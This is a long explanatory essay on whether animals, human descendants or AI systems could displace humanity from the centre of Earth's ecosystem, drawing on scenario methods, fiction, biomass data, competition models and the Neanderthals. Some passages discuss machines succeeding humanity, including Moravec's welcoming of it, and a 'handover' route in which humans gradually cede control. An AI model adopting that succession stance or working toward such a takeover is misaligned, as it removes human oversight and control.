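# Could Other Species or AI Systems Displace Humanity from the Centre of the Ecosystem?

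## The premise and where it comes from

Humans are one of several million species, and they hold a position on Earth that no other living species shares. They take a disproportionate share of what land and sea produce, alter other organisms' living conditions, and determine much of how the whole system changes. This position can be called the centre of the ecosystem, and ecologists have several measures of how far humans hold it.

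Forecasts for the coming century disagree about population, climate, wealth and war, but nearly all assume that humans will stay at the centre, and few state that assumption. The French biophysicist Pierre Lecomte du Noüy stated it outright in the 1940s, when he wrote that the human path now separates from that of other living beings, "which he will always dominate". The anthropologist Loren Eiseley quoted the line to attack it. In *Is Man Here To Stay?*, Eiseley (1950) reconstructed the reasoning behind such statements: evolution moves upward, humans are the most intelligent form of life, and so they will either go on dominating the Earth or give rise to something better that does. He rejected the first step, pointing out that evolutionists find no inner principle that keeps improving an organism once it has settled into its surroundings.

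Displacement is the loss of humanity's central position to another species or some other kind of system, whether humans die out or survive in a lesser position. A person who assumes displacement in order to work out what would follow, without claiming that it is likely, is using it as a scenario premise.

### Premise, prediction and preference

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* dates scenarios as a formal tool to the late 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American military think tank, used them to compare weapons systems and strategies. Researchers have since developed several rival classifications. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. A prediction answers the first question, and a preference lies behind the third.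 A scenario premise belongs with the second, so a person can adopt it while thinking it improbable or hoping it never comes true.

The premise still needs support, because otherwise any fantasy would qualify. In *Strategic Foresight* (2012), Peter Bishop, a futurist at the University of Houston, shows where that support could come from. He begins with the point that each item of evidence bears on a forecast only through an assumption, and that every assumption has an opposite. The analyst therefore writes down the expected future, lists the evidence for it, finds the assumption behind each item, and asks whether there are reasons to believe the opposite. If there are, the opposite becomes the basis of another scenario.

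Bishop's toy example is a forecast that the United States and China will go to war within twenty years. One piece of evidence is that major powers have often fought each other, particularly when one was established and the other rising. This evidence counts only if the present resembles the past, which is open to doubt because economies are now more integrated. The forecast also assumes that China believes it is strong enough to challenge the American military. Without these two assumptions, it becomes plausible that China will instead lead East Asia with American acquiescence.

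The same steps apply to human centrality. The evidence for it is that no other species has contested humanity's place in all of written history. The assumption is that the conditions behind this record will persist, and above all that no competitor with comparable abilities will appear. Bishop rates an assumption highly when there is little reason to believe its opposite. The displacement premise therefore deserves attention to the extent that there are biological or technical reasons to expect such a competitor, or to expect humans to lose what now protects them. Those reasons can grow stronger or weaker over time, so people can track them.

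Joseph Voros, a futurist at Swinburne University in Melbourne, calls a future plausible if present knowledge does not exclude it, and merely possible if it depends on knowledge that nobody yet has, as the warp drive of *Star Trek* does (*A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, 2001). Some versions of displacement are plausible in this sense, such as rats growing large over fifty million years, which would require no unknown process. Others are merely possible, such as a mind that is half human and half machine, which would require a good deal that nobody now knows how to do. A future can also change category as knowledge grows. For Voros, the Moon landing was only possible in 1961 and became plausible during the decade, as the missing knowledge arrived.

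A premise like this can be useful even if it is very unlikely. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) explains that analysts who run stress tests deliberately choose extreme scenarios to assess the effects of unlikely events. Testing human centrality in the same way shows which laws, plans and moral claims would still make sense if humans no longer held the deciding position.

### The biological line

Novelists, naturalists and engineers have proposed versions of the premise, some about living successors to humanity and others about machines. Some of these writers only imagined the displacement, while others predicted or recommended it.

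H. G. Wells did the most to start the first line. In *The Time Machine* (1895), humanity has split into two degenerate branches, the idle Eloi and the underground Morlocks who eat them, and much later giant crabs live on a dying shore. Humanity declines through comfort, because people who face no danger lose the intelligence they once needed to survive it. Wells had already written in an essay, *The Extinction of Man* (1894), "Man's complacent assumption of the future is too confident", and he offered four ways in which it might fail: large crustaceans that come ashore, octopuses that acquire a taste for people, the migratory ants of Central Africa, and a new disease.

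Of the four threats, Wells explains most fully how the ants might spread. Birds or other predators that eat ants presumably hold them back, and European settlers might unintentionally kill off those predators. The disease is a different sort of threat, because a bacillus that killed everybody would leave the centre empty rather than occupy it. Wells did not predict that any of the four would happen, but wanted readers to notice how little basis they had for their confidence.

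Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher and novelist, imagined a successor that arises from humanity itself. His novel *Odd John* (Stapledon, 1935) tells the life of a mutant prodigy who concludes that he belongs to a new kind of being. Black Gate's *Let's Found a New Species* credits the novel with coining the name "Homo superior". John gathers twenty-one others on a Pacific island, six Great Powers send warships, and the whole colony dies. John had put its chances at less than one in a million. The novel suggests that superior intelligence may not be enough to displace humanity, because an incumbent species may recognise a rival and destroy it while it is still few in number.

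*After Man* (1981), by Dougal Dixon, a Scottish writer trained in geology, imagines the Earth fifty million years after humans and today's other dominant animals have disappeared. In its North American forests, as Elbein describes them in *A Trippy ’80s Book on Life After Humans Is Now More Relevant*, large rats hunt the deer-like descendants of rabbits. Dixon told Scientific American, in the interview *Of After Man, The New Dinosaurs and Greenworld*, that the crabs in *The Time Machine* had struck him as a child. He said the book grew out of asking what would evolve to replace whales if they died out, which he answered with a penguin the size of a whale.

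Dixon's future is a case of vacancy, in which humans disappear without being defeated by another species, and other species later fill the space. At a British Association meeting in 1984, he attributed the disappearance to over-population, misuse of resources and pollution, according to NZPA's *Giant rats might inherit Earth after mankind*. No single animal in his future takes over the whole human position. Dixon described his method as using "fictitious examples of factual processes", and of all these authors he comes closest to a scenario premise in the strict sense, since he makes no claim about whether or when humans will disappear.

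In *Future Evolution* (2001), the palaeontologist Peter Ward uses the same biology as Dixon but, unlike Dixon, assumes that humans survive. He expects evolution to continue around them, with rats, pigs, crows and dandelions doing well because they can live in a world that people have made. He thinks a new human species is very unlikely, because it would need a population that stays isolated, and he allows that humanity may last for hundreds of millions of years.

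### The machine line

Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a letter to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius (*Babbage Meets Darwin*). The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), treats machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. Butler argues that human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on organisms, keeping useful designs and discarding the rest. He adds that engineers keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he predicts will be to machines what intellect has been to humans.

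From this Butler concluded that people were building their own successors "in the supremacy of the earth". He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and probably to live better for it, because the machines would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He did not expect the machines to kill anyone. Butler writes playfully (he imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but he presents the outcome as a prediction that no truly philosophic mind can question. He also opposes it, and demands the destruction of every machine.

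The roboticist Hans Moravec predicts the same succession in *Mind Children* (1988) and welcomes it. He argues that people inherit both genes and a body of culture, which they store in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than genes do, but it still needs people to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without human help, and humanity will find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

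The two arguments differ on reproduction. Butler thought humans would be safe, as domestic animals, because machines could not breed without them, though he conceded that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs. Moravec supposes that machines will be able to reproduce on their own, which removes Butler's reason for thinking humans safe. James Lovelock's *Novacene* (2019) is a later work in this line of argument.

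### Why the idea persuades people

Human dominance is recent. Eiseley compared the roughly 7,000 years of civilisation with the more than 80 million years that, by his figures, ants had lived much as they do now. Ants also build cities, store food and, in some species, grow crops.

Human dominance also depends on a narrow set of abilities. Eiseley borrowed the "law of the unspecialized" from the nineteenth-century naturalist Edward Drinker Cope, though Eiseley was careful to call it a generalisation. It holds that new dominant groups descend from small, adaptable forms. The first amphibians came from a slow-swimming fish that lived in foul water, and the first mammals from a minor reptile that was beginning to regulate its blood temperature. Specialists flourish until their niche disappears, as an anteater's would if the social insects died out. The large human brain is also a specialisation,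 and relying on it might eventually leave humans vulnerable in the same way.

Eiseley doubted that this applied to humans. Culture lets people change their way of life without waiting for their bodies to change, and he wondered whether the brain had made humans the first organism to be both highly specialised and adaptable. He thought self-extinction extremely unlikely because humans are so numerous and widespread, and that they might last as ants have if they mastered their destructiveness. He still concluded that Cope's law would one day apply again.

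The third consideration is the fossil record. Wells and Eiseley both rely heavily on it, arguing that every earlier dominant form lost its place and that humans should not expect to be an exception. The record supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. The great reptiles were a large group of species that prevailed for well over a hundred million years, so their end is almost no guide to what one species should expect in the next thousand. Newcomers also often did not defeat the forms they followed. Eiseley describes new groups spreading into regions whose earlier occupants were already dead, and Wells admits that the giant mammals of South America vanished "without any considerable rivals". These cases are better evidence that newcomers filled empty places than that they drove out earlier forms. Humans can also study their rivals and plan against them, which no earlier dominant animal could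 do.

Wells also claimed from the fossil record that no really dominant species was ever succeeded by its own descendants. If that were a rule, it would count against our being succeeded by posthumans, meaning beings outside the present species that descend from humans or that humans make. It could hardly settle whether machines could replace us, because the fossil record contains no case of a dominant species building its replacement.

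### The candidates and their timescales

Besides existing animals, human descendants and AI systems, two candidates have had less attention. One is an animal whose abilities humans have deliberately enhanced. The classic fictional case is Stapledon's novel *Sirius* (1944), about a dog with human-level intelligence. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf* reports that some critics think it the best book with a nonhuman protagonist. The other candidate is a combination of humans and AI. *The Essays*, a collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, contains experts' views on how people will cope with digital change. In it, Jaak Tepandi saw little hope that human coping mechanisms would change much in the next few decades, and wrote that "at best, we can hope for the integration of humans and artificial organisms". The futurist Jim Dator argued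 in the same collection that humans have been turning into cyborgs for thousands of years.

| Candidate | What would bring it to the centre | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Existing animals | Evolution, most likely after humans have gone | Tens of millions of years; Dixon chose 50 million |
| Engineered animals | Humans raise the abilities of another species | Decades or centuries, with no firm estimate |
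| Human descendants | Genetic engineering, or natural formation of a new species | Centuries with engineering, far longer without it |
| AI systems | Machines that maintain, copy and improve themselves | Decades to a century for Moravec |
| Human-AI composites | Humans and machines join into one unit | Decades at the earliest |

A novelist or an engineer chose several of these dates without basing them on measurements. *Man After Man*, Dixon's 1990 book on engineered human descendants, recounts human evolution up to the present, then starts its future two hundred years from now, with people redesigned to live in water and in a vacuum. Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) spreads its human future over two billion years. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of his book, Moravec expected machines to match humans in reasoning and in dealing with their physical surroundings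 within forty years, which would be 2028 counting from publication. Complex life on Earth also has an outer limit, which Ward puts roughly 500 million years away, when a brighter Sun and falling carbon dioxide will have made the planet too hot.

An animal that needs fifty million years to take the centre can do so only if humans, their descendants and their machines have all left it free in the meantime, so its chances depend on what happens with the candidates that need only fifty years. The evidence on animals comes from palaeontology and evolutionary biology, while the evidence on AI systems and composites comes from engineering, economics and the study of institutions.

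## What the centre is and what would count as losing it

Rats, redesigned humans or machines could displace humanity only by taking something that humans now have, and people who call humans the dominant species disagree about what that is. Some mean that humans and their animals outweigh the rest. Others mean that humans take more energy and plant growth than any other species, or that they alter other species' lives the most. The phrase can also mean that human decisions determine how the whole system develops, or that humans matter more morally than other creatures. Ecologists have measured weight, energy use and influence, and which organism ranks first depends on the measure.

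### Weight

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each major group of organisms contains. They measured carbon because it does not vary with water content, whereas total weight would greatly overstate the biomass of a watery animal such as a jellyfish. For bacteria and similar cells in the sea, they multiplied other researchers' cell counts at various depths by the volume of water at each depth and by the carbon in a typical cell.

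All life on Earth contains an estimated 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion and bacteria about 70 billion. All animals together hold about 2 billion, and humans hold 0.06 billion, roughly a hundredth of one per cent of the total. A single species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much as humanity. The uncertainty is large (a factor of ten for bacteria and five for animals), but no plausible error would bring humans near the top. *The sizes of life*, a census by body size, similarly finds that living matter is concentrated in the smallest bodies, mainly bacteria and archaea, and the largest, mainly plants.

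Humans rank much higher by weight among mammals. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals weigh less than half what they did then. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that humanity alone grew from about 50 million to 420 million tonnes, partly because the average person is now about 30 per cent heavier.

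Even among mammals, humans may not rank first by biomass. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives cattle 38 per cent of the total, humans 36 per cent and all wild mammals 5 per cent. It assumes that people, including children, weigh 50 kilograms on average, which puts human biomass at just under 400 million tonnes. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) assumes about 54 kilograms and gets 430 million. Scientific American puts cattle at 420 million tonnes, between the two human estimates. Whether humans or cattle rank first therefore depends on whether the average person is assumed to weigh 50 or 54 kilograms.

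Comparisons with the world before humans spread are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues calculate that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled, even though the mass of wild mammals has fallen to about a sixth of what it was. Their baseline for land mammals is a 2008 estimate by the palaeoecologist Anthony Barnosky. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* disputes that baseline, arguing that large herbivores may once have been much more abundant. If they were, humans have replaced more wild mammals, and added less to the total, than the usual figures suggest.

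Weight can also include what people build. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) adds up the concrete, gravel, brick, asphalt, metal and other solid objects that people have made and still use. In 1900 these weighed about 3 per cent as much as all living things, measured dry. Their weight has since doubled about every twenty years, and the paper calculates that it would overtake that of living things in 2020, give or take six years. The date becomes 2013 if demolished and discarded objects count, and 2037 if the weight of living things includes their water. The data on objects run only to 2014, and later figures are extrapolated.

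The crossing point is a good measure of how much rock people have made into useful things. It cannot show that anything holds the centre, because concrete now outweighs most kinds of organism without controlling them.

### Energy and plant growth

Nearly all life on land depends on what plants produce, so ecologists can ask how much of that production one species takes. Their usual measure is "human appropriation of net primary production", where net primary production is the carbon that plants fix in a year minus what they use in respiration. In *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production*, Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007) call the measure a prominent indicator of "human domination of the biosphere".

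The calculation has two parts. One is the carbon in everything that people harvest or burn, including crops, timber, the grass that livestock eat and whatever is lost in fires that people cause. The other is growth that never takes place because people have changed the land, as when a field that lies bare for half the year replaces a forest. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, used a global vegetation model to estimate what natural vegetation would have produced, then expressed the sum of the two parts as a share of it:

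appropriation = (harvested or burned growth + growth lost to land use) ÷ potential natural growth

The human share was 13 per cent in 1910 and 25 per cent in 2005. Over the same period the population grew about fourfold and the world economy about seventeenfold, so the human share rose much more slowly than either. Krausmann and colleagues attribute this mainly to higher crop yields. In the early twentieth century, harvesting a tonne of carbon meant appropriating about 2.1 tonnes, because converted land produced so much less than the vegetation it replaced. By 2005 the figure had fallen to 1.6 tonnes.

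*Ecological science and tomorrow's world* cites an older estimate that puts human use at about 40 per cent. Much of the difference arises because the broader count includes growth on managed land that nobody harvests. Either figure is remarkable for one species among millions, but both depend on first deciding who is using what. Krausmann and colleagues count the grass that a cow eats as human consumption. That is reasonable, because people breed the cow, fence the pasture and eat the beef, but counting it this way partly assumes the human control that the result seems to demonstrate. An observer who knew nothing about farming would attribute much of the same grass to cattle.

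Measuring plant growth also leaves out most of the energy that sets humans apart. According to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world*, foragers spent about a tenth of a calorie to obtain one calorie of food, while people in industrial food systems spend about ten, mostly from fossil fuels. Factories accounted for 55 per cent of the atmospheric nitrogen fixed in 2007. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that human transport uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, some 300 times as much as all wild land mammals and birds use to move around. They estimate that fish as a group also use about 30,000 terawatt-hours, and put the uncertainty of these estimates at about threefold.

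### Influence on other species

A rare species can affect an ecosystem more than a common one. In the 1960s Robert Paine removed a predatory starfish from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State, and mussels crowded out many other species. He used the term keystone species for animals whose effects are large relative to their biomass. Worm and Paine (2016), in *Humans as a Hyperkeystone Species*, place humans one level higher because humans act on other keystone species in many habitats at once. For example, hunters indirectly destroyed kelp forests along parts of the Pacific coast by killing the sea otters, which allowed sea urchins to multiply and eat the kelp.

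The most detailed figures are on predation. The biologist Chris Darimont introduced the word "super-predator" for humans in 2015 because they exploit other species at high rates and often take adults. In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* (2023), Darimont, Cooke and colleagues examined International Union for Conservation of Nature records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people kill or capture 14,663 of them, or 31 per cent. People use only about 55 per cent of those species for food. On land, they take nearly twice as many species for the pet trade as for eating.

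The study compared humans with 19 other predators whose diets are well studied, among them the jaguar and the bigeye tuna, by counting the species people take within each predator's range. People exploited between about 5 and 300 times as many species as these predators did. They also took every species that jaguars eat and 30 per cent of those that bigeye tuna eat, so they may compete with other predators as well as kill them.

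These numbers describe humanity more as a trading system than as an animal. Darimont and colleagues mention an analysis of some 800,000 kills by subsistence hunters, who took 504 vertebrate species, about 3 per cent of the species that people exploit today. The rest of the niche depends on trawlers, refrigerated shipping and collectors on other continents. Local hunters can still have a heavy effect. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half the estimated weight of mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Human hunters also do not simply replace the predators they kill off, as *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* argues. Where wolves and big cats disappear, grazing animals and smaller predators can multiply despite human hunting.

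An ecologist could object that an ecosystem has no centre, because it is a network of organisms that eat, shelter, infect and fertilise one another. On this view, "centre" is a political word that does not belong in biology.

Influence within a network can nevertheless be measured, and ecologists do so by comparing the network with and without a given species. They often use a ratio called community importance:

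importance = (T with the species − T without it) ÷ (T with the species × p)

T is whatever the ecologist wants to explain, such as the number of species present, and p is the species' share of total biomass. Suppose a predator makes up 1 per cent of the biomass on a shore, and removing it cuts the number of species from 20 to 10. Its importance is 10 ÷ (20 × 0.01), or 50, so its effect is fifty times what its abundance alone would suggest.

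Modellers can study human influence by adding humans to simulated food webs, since removing humans from the Earth is impossible. *The roles and impacts of human hunter-gatherers in North Pacific marine food webs* used about a hundred stable webs, averaging 41 species each, and added an omnivore that ate widely and switched prey as human foragers do. On average, about four species died out when the omnivore fed strongly on none of its prey, about six when it fed strongly on a tenth of them, and about eight when it fed strongly on half, after which the losses levelled off. An animal's influence therefore depends on how heavily it feeds on its prey as well as on how many species it eats.

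The reply works for influence on a stated quantity, T, but it does not identify one centre for all purposes, because the highest-ranked organism can change depending on whether T is species counts, soil carbon or oxygen. The comparison can also confuse influence with being needed. If all plants vanished, almost every animal would starve. Humans are dominant, but their loss would harm only the species that live on human crops, waste and care.

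### Direction and moral importance

We have no direct measure of the power to set the direction of change. The closest evidence is how much the future of other life depends on human choices. Krausmann and colleagues projected that the human share of plant growth would reach 27 to 29 per cent by 2050 if past trends continued, and 44 per cent if governments and companies turned to plant-based fuel on a large scale. Energy policy could therefore determine how about 15 per cent of the potential plant growth on land is used. Political change has already affected the human share, which fell from 22 to 16 per cent in the Soviet Union and eastern Europe when communism collapsed and farming there shrank.

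Steering a change, as opposed to merely causing it, requires the capacity to correct it deliberately. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* describes human culture as having become "a significant global force", yet nobody intended much of what that force has done, including the warming of the climate. Humans can at least discover such effects and argue about whether to stop them, even though no single body decides for humanity.

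Moral importance is a separate question. If cattle can suffer, their suffering matters whatever their share of the world's biomass. Likewise, people did not become more valuable when they took up farming, and they would not become less valuable if something else took the central position. Anyone who fears that displacement would make human lives worthless is relying on a moral premise that does not come from ecology.

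The differences between the senses show up most clearly in organisms that have a strong claim to the centre on one of them.

| Organism | Best claim to the centre | Weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ants | Vast numbers, and constant work moving soil and seeds | Many species, and all land arthropods together hold only 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon |
| Cyanobacteria | They put oxygen into the air, and the parts of plant cells that perform photosynthesis descend from them | They could not detect or alter what they were doing |
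| Wheat | People clear, water and fertilise land for it on every inhabited continent | Farmers decide how much of it to grow |
| Cattle | About as heavy as humanity, and perhaps heavier | People control their breeding, movement and slaughter |

Cyanobacteria have the best case of the four. More than two billion years ago they began to change the atmosphere for every organism that came after them, a change humans have not matched. If only the size of an effect matters, they probably belong at the centre and the human period is an episode. The case for crops rests partly on their mass, which Bar-On and colleagues estimate at about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a hundred times that of humans. Some writers also say that wheat domesticated people, and wheat has certainly gained from the arrangement. But people can respond if the wheat fails, which a wheat plant cannot do if people decide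 to grow maize instead.

Displacement therefore has to mean more than being outweighed, because by that measure cattle might already have displaced us. If one species took the most resources, another had the most influence on other life and a third set the direction of change, the third should count most, since it could alter both resource use and influence. A practical sign of loss would be that humans could no longer change how land, energy or other species were used, even if they wanted to, because another species or system determined it. A smaller human population would not be enough. Humanity could fall to one billion people and keep its position if nothing else could take it.

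### Five routes

The position can pass to something else in five ways, which differ in what happens to humans and in who brings it about.

Exclusion is the harshest outcome. A competitor takes what humans need, or attacks them, until none are left. The colony in Stapledon's *Odd John* feared exclusion by ordinary humanity and suffered it. In demotion, the competitor becomes dominant but humans survive in a lower position, much as gorillas' survival depends on what people choose to do.

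Humanity could leave the centre vacant by going extinct, as in Dixon's *After Man*, without any competitor displacing it. A successor may not arise for millions of years, and it need not be as capable as humans were, because it never has to compete with them.

In a handover, humans give up the position themselves, either in a single deliberate act or through many small acts of delegation that nobody regards as surrender. Handover and demotion can both end with humans alive but no longer making the decisions. They differ in how humans get there, and so in what might prevent it. Resisting a competitor takes strength, but to avoid a handover people need to notice that they are giving up control while they can still stop.

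Merger means that humans and another system become parts of one new unit, and that unit holds the position. Biology has precedents, such as mitochondria, which release energy inside our cells and descend from free-living bacteria that became part of a larger cell. A person using a tool or a farmer keeping a herd has not merged with it in this sense, because each part can still separate and continue without the other.

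These routes can follow one another. Humans might hand over control to machines, be demoted, and die out centuries later from an unrelated cause. So it helps to name the route at each stage of a scenario as well as its final outcome.

### When a competitor excludes and when it only demotes

Exclusion and demotion both begin with a competitor, and a pair of equations from the 1920s shows what separates them. Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, and Vito Volterra, an Italian one, devised them independently. They describe two species that live in the same place and use some of the same resources:

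dN1/dt = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a12 × N2) ÷ K1)

dN2/dt = r2 × N2 × (1 − (N2 + a21 × N1) ÷ K2)

N1 and N2 are the numbers of each species, and the left-hand side is how fast each number changes. The growth rates r1 and r2 apply when a species is rare and has no rivals. The carrying capacities K1 and K2 are the numbers of each species that the place could support if the other were absent. The competition coefficient a12 is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, measured in members of species 1. If a12 is 0.8, ten members of species 2 use up as much of what species 1 needs as eight more members of species 1 would.

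Let species 1 be the incumbent, with K1 = 100, and species 2 the newcomer, with K2 = 150 and a21 = 0.5. The incumbent begins at its full 100 and a few newcomers arrive. Their growth term is 1 − (0.5 × 100) ÷ 150, or about 0.67, which is positive, so they multiply and the incumbent cannot keep them out.

The outcome depends on a12. If it is 0.8, then once the newcomers reach 150, they use as much of the incumbent's resources as 120 incumbents would, and the place can support only 100. A small remaining group of incumbents then has a growth term of 1 − 120 ÷ 100, or −0.2, so it shrinks each year until the newcomers stand at 150 and the incumbent at zero. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

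Now suppose that a12 is 0.5. The 150 newcomers take up only 75 places, and a small group of incumbents can grow. Both populations settle where neither is changing, which means that both of these hold:

N1 + 0.5 × N2 = 100

N2 + 0.5 × N1 = 150

Solving the equations gives N1 = 33.3 and N2 = 133.3. The incumbent survives at a third of its old numbers but makes up only a fifth of the combined population, so it has lost first place, at least by headcount.

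The newcomer excludes the incumbent if a12 is above K1 ÷ K2, which here is about 0.67, and both persist if it is below. The newcomer has the higher carrying capacity in both cases, so that advantage alone does not determine the outcome. The coefficient a12 rises with the overlap in what the two species need and with how much each newcomer consumes. If the newcomers lived entirely on something the incumbent did not use, a12 would be zero and the incumbent would stay at 100 however numerous the newcomers became.

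In the 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause saw both outcomes in laboratory cultures of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. When two species fed on the same bacteria in the same water, one eliminated the other. When he paired one of these species with a third that fed mainly near the bottom of the tube, the two lived together.

Partial overlap protects an incumbent only up to a point. If a12 stays at 0.5 but the newcomer raises its own carrying capacity, as humans did with farming, the incumbent's equilibrium reaches zero at K2 = 200. With a12 at 0.1, the newcomer would have to reach 1,000, which is still possible. A demotion that looks stable can therefore become exclusion without any new hostility if the dominant species keeps expanding into what the other needs.

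Exclusion can also be slow. If the incumbent's growth rate is 1 per cent a year and its growth term is −0.2, it shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year once the newcomers are established. A group of 10,000 would take about 4,600 years to shrink to one, and people in any one generation might not notice that they were losing.

The equations use fixed coefficients, whereas real species change their diets, move away or evolve. They contain no chance events, so a population can fall to a tenth of an individual and recover. They also omit predation, disease, interbreeding and mutual benefit, the last of which explains why there are so many cattle. They measure only population size, which doesn't determine who holds the centre. Thirty-three incumbents who made all the decisions would still hold it. For humans the most important omission may be foresight, since people can see a competitor's numbers rising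 and act to change a12.

### The Neanderthals as a historical test

The displacement of the Neanderthals is the only one that involved beings much like us. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years, made complex tools, used fire and hunted large animals. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans had spread into Europe. They were among the top predators where they lived, but they never dominated the planet as humans do now, so their case is better evidence about the routes to displacement than about the centre itself.

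Timing and overlap support competition, which would make this a case of exclusion. Chemical traces in Neanderthal bones suggest they ate a lot of meat, and the animal bones at their sites come largely from horses, reindeer, bison and other big herbivores that modern humans also hunted. Both groups used the same valleys and sometimes the same caves, so a12 in the model was probably high. Modern humans may also have had a higher carrying capacity, perhaps because they ate a wider range of foods or kept up contacts over longer distances, but archaeologists disagree about how large these differences were.

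Modern humans did not replace Neanderthals in a single advance. Excavators at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, attribute a layer about 54,000 years old to modern humans, and found signs of Neanderthals again above it. If they are right, the first modern humans in that area did not last. Modern humans may still have outcompeted Neanderthals later, but this counts against the idea that they did so wherever they appeared.

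Interbreeding suggests that Neanderthals merged with modern humans. Most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa have between 1 and 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, and people in Africa generally have less. Cavers at Peştera cu Oase in Romania found the jawbone of a man who lived about 40,000 years ago and had a Neanderthal ancestor four to six generations back. The two groups were therefore still having children together in Europe shortly before the Neanderthals disappeared.

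If the two groups had merged freely, though, the Neanderthal share of DNA should reflect their relative numbers. One Neanderthal for every ten modern humans would have left about 9 per cent. Natural selection later removed some Neanderthal DNA, so the present share is not a direct measure of how many people joined the other group. Even so, no new population formed with a way of life drawn equally from both, and the Oase man's group seems to have left few or no descendants among later Europeans. "Merger" is therefore a much better description of what happened to some Neanderthal genes than of what happened to the Neanderthals themselves.

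The third explanation is that there were too few Neanderthals. Their genomes show little variety, and geneticists usually estimate the breeding population in the low thousands. One Neanderthal woman from the Altai Mountains in Siberia had parents about as closely related as half-siblings. In small, scattered groups, inbreeding lowers fertility, people struggle to find partners, and a run of bad winters or a chance shortage of girls can wipe out a whole band. If such losses alone ended the Neanderthals, modern humans filled a vacancy by moving into land that was already emptying.

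Dates could in principle distinguish exclusion from vacancy, because exclusion implies that the two groups overlapped in each region before the Neanderthals vanished, while vacancy implies a gap. But radiocarbon dating is near its limit at 40,000 years, and errors of centuries or more can hide a gap or create a false one. The surviving sites are also a small sample of those that once existed.

A small population alone does not easily explain when Neanderthals died out. They had survived repeated ice ages, probably at low density throughout, and it would be a considerable coincidence if they had disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival without modern humans contributing. The climate was unstable at the time, which weakens this argument a little, but it had been unstable before.

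Competition and small numbers also work together. A competitor that would only reduce a large population from 100 to 33 may wipe out a small one, because a group at a third of its old size is much more exposed to bad luck. So an outcome that counts as demotion in the equations can end in extinction. I doubt this is the full story of the Neanderthals, since disease may also have mattered, but it fits the evidence better than competition or small numbers alone.

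The archaeological record shows nothing like a handover from Neanderthals to modern humans. Some late Neanderthals may have copied ornaments or toolmaking methods from modern humans, but archaeologists have found no sign that they came to depend on the newcomers. If Neanderthals were demoted, that stage lasted at most a few thousand years, during which the remaining Neanderthals lived in shrinking areas beside a more numerous people.

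## Whether another animal species could take the place

Another animal species could take the centre only if the Earth stayed habitable for long enough, some lineage evolved technological intelligence in that time, and no other species held that position when it did. Technological intelligence here means the ability to accumulate tools and knowledge over generations until a species can alter its surroundings on purpose. Animals without it can exceed humans in total mass, as cattle may already do, but they cannot decide how land and energy are used.

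The chances of the three conditions multiply, so a person who thinks two of them nearly certain can still think the outcome very unlikely.

### How much time is left

The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and this will eventually kill the Earth's plants. Warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. If this effect is strong, the planet will stay cool but plants will run out of carbon dioxide, and if it is weak, they will die from the heat instead.

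Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, review four decades of estimates of when plant life will end. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated 100 million years from now, because they assumed that plants would die once carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million. Ten years later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out that maize, sugar cane and similar plants can survive at 10 parts per million, which raised the estimate to 900 million years. Most later models gave between 500 million and 1.1 billion years.

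Recent estimates are longer. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) argues that weathering may respond only weakly to temperature, in which case plants would die of heat and may last nearly twice as long as scientists had thought. A follow-up, *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025), finds that strong chemical reactions between seawater and the ocean floor would shorten a lifespan of 1.86 billion years by about 300 million years. Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model, which warms less under a brighter Sun than simpler models. They estimate 1.35 billion years if plants starve at 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, 1.84 billion if some survive down to 1 part per million, and 1.87 billion if heat is the limit.

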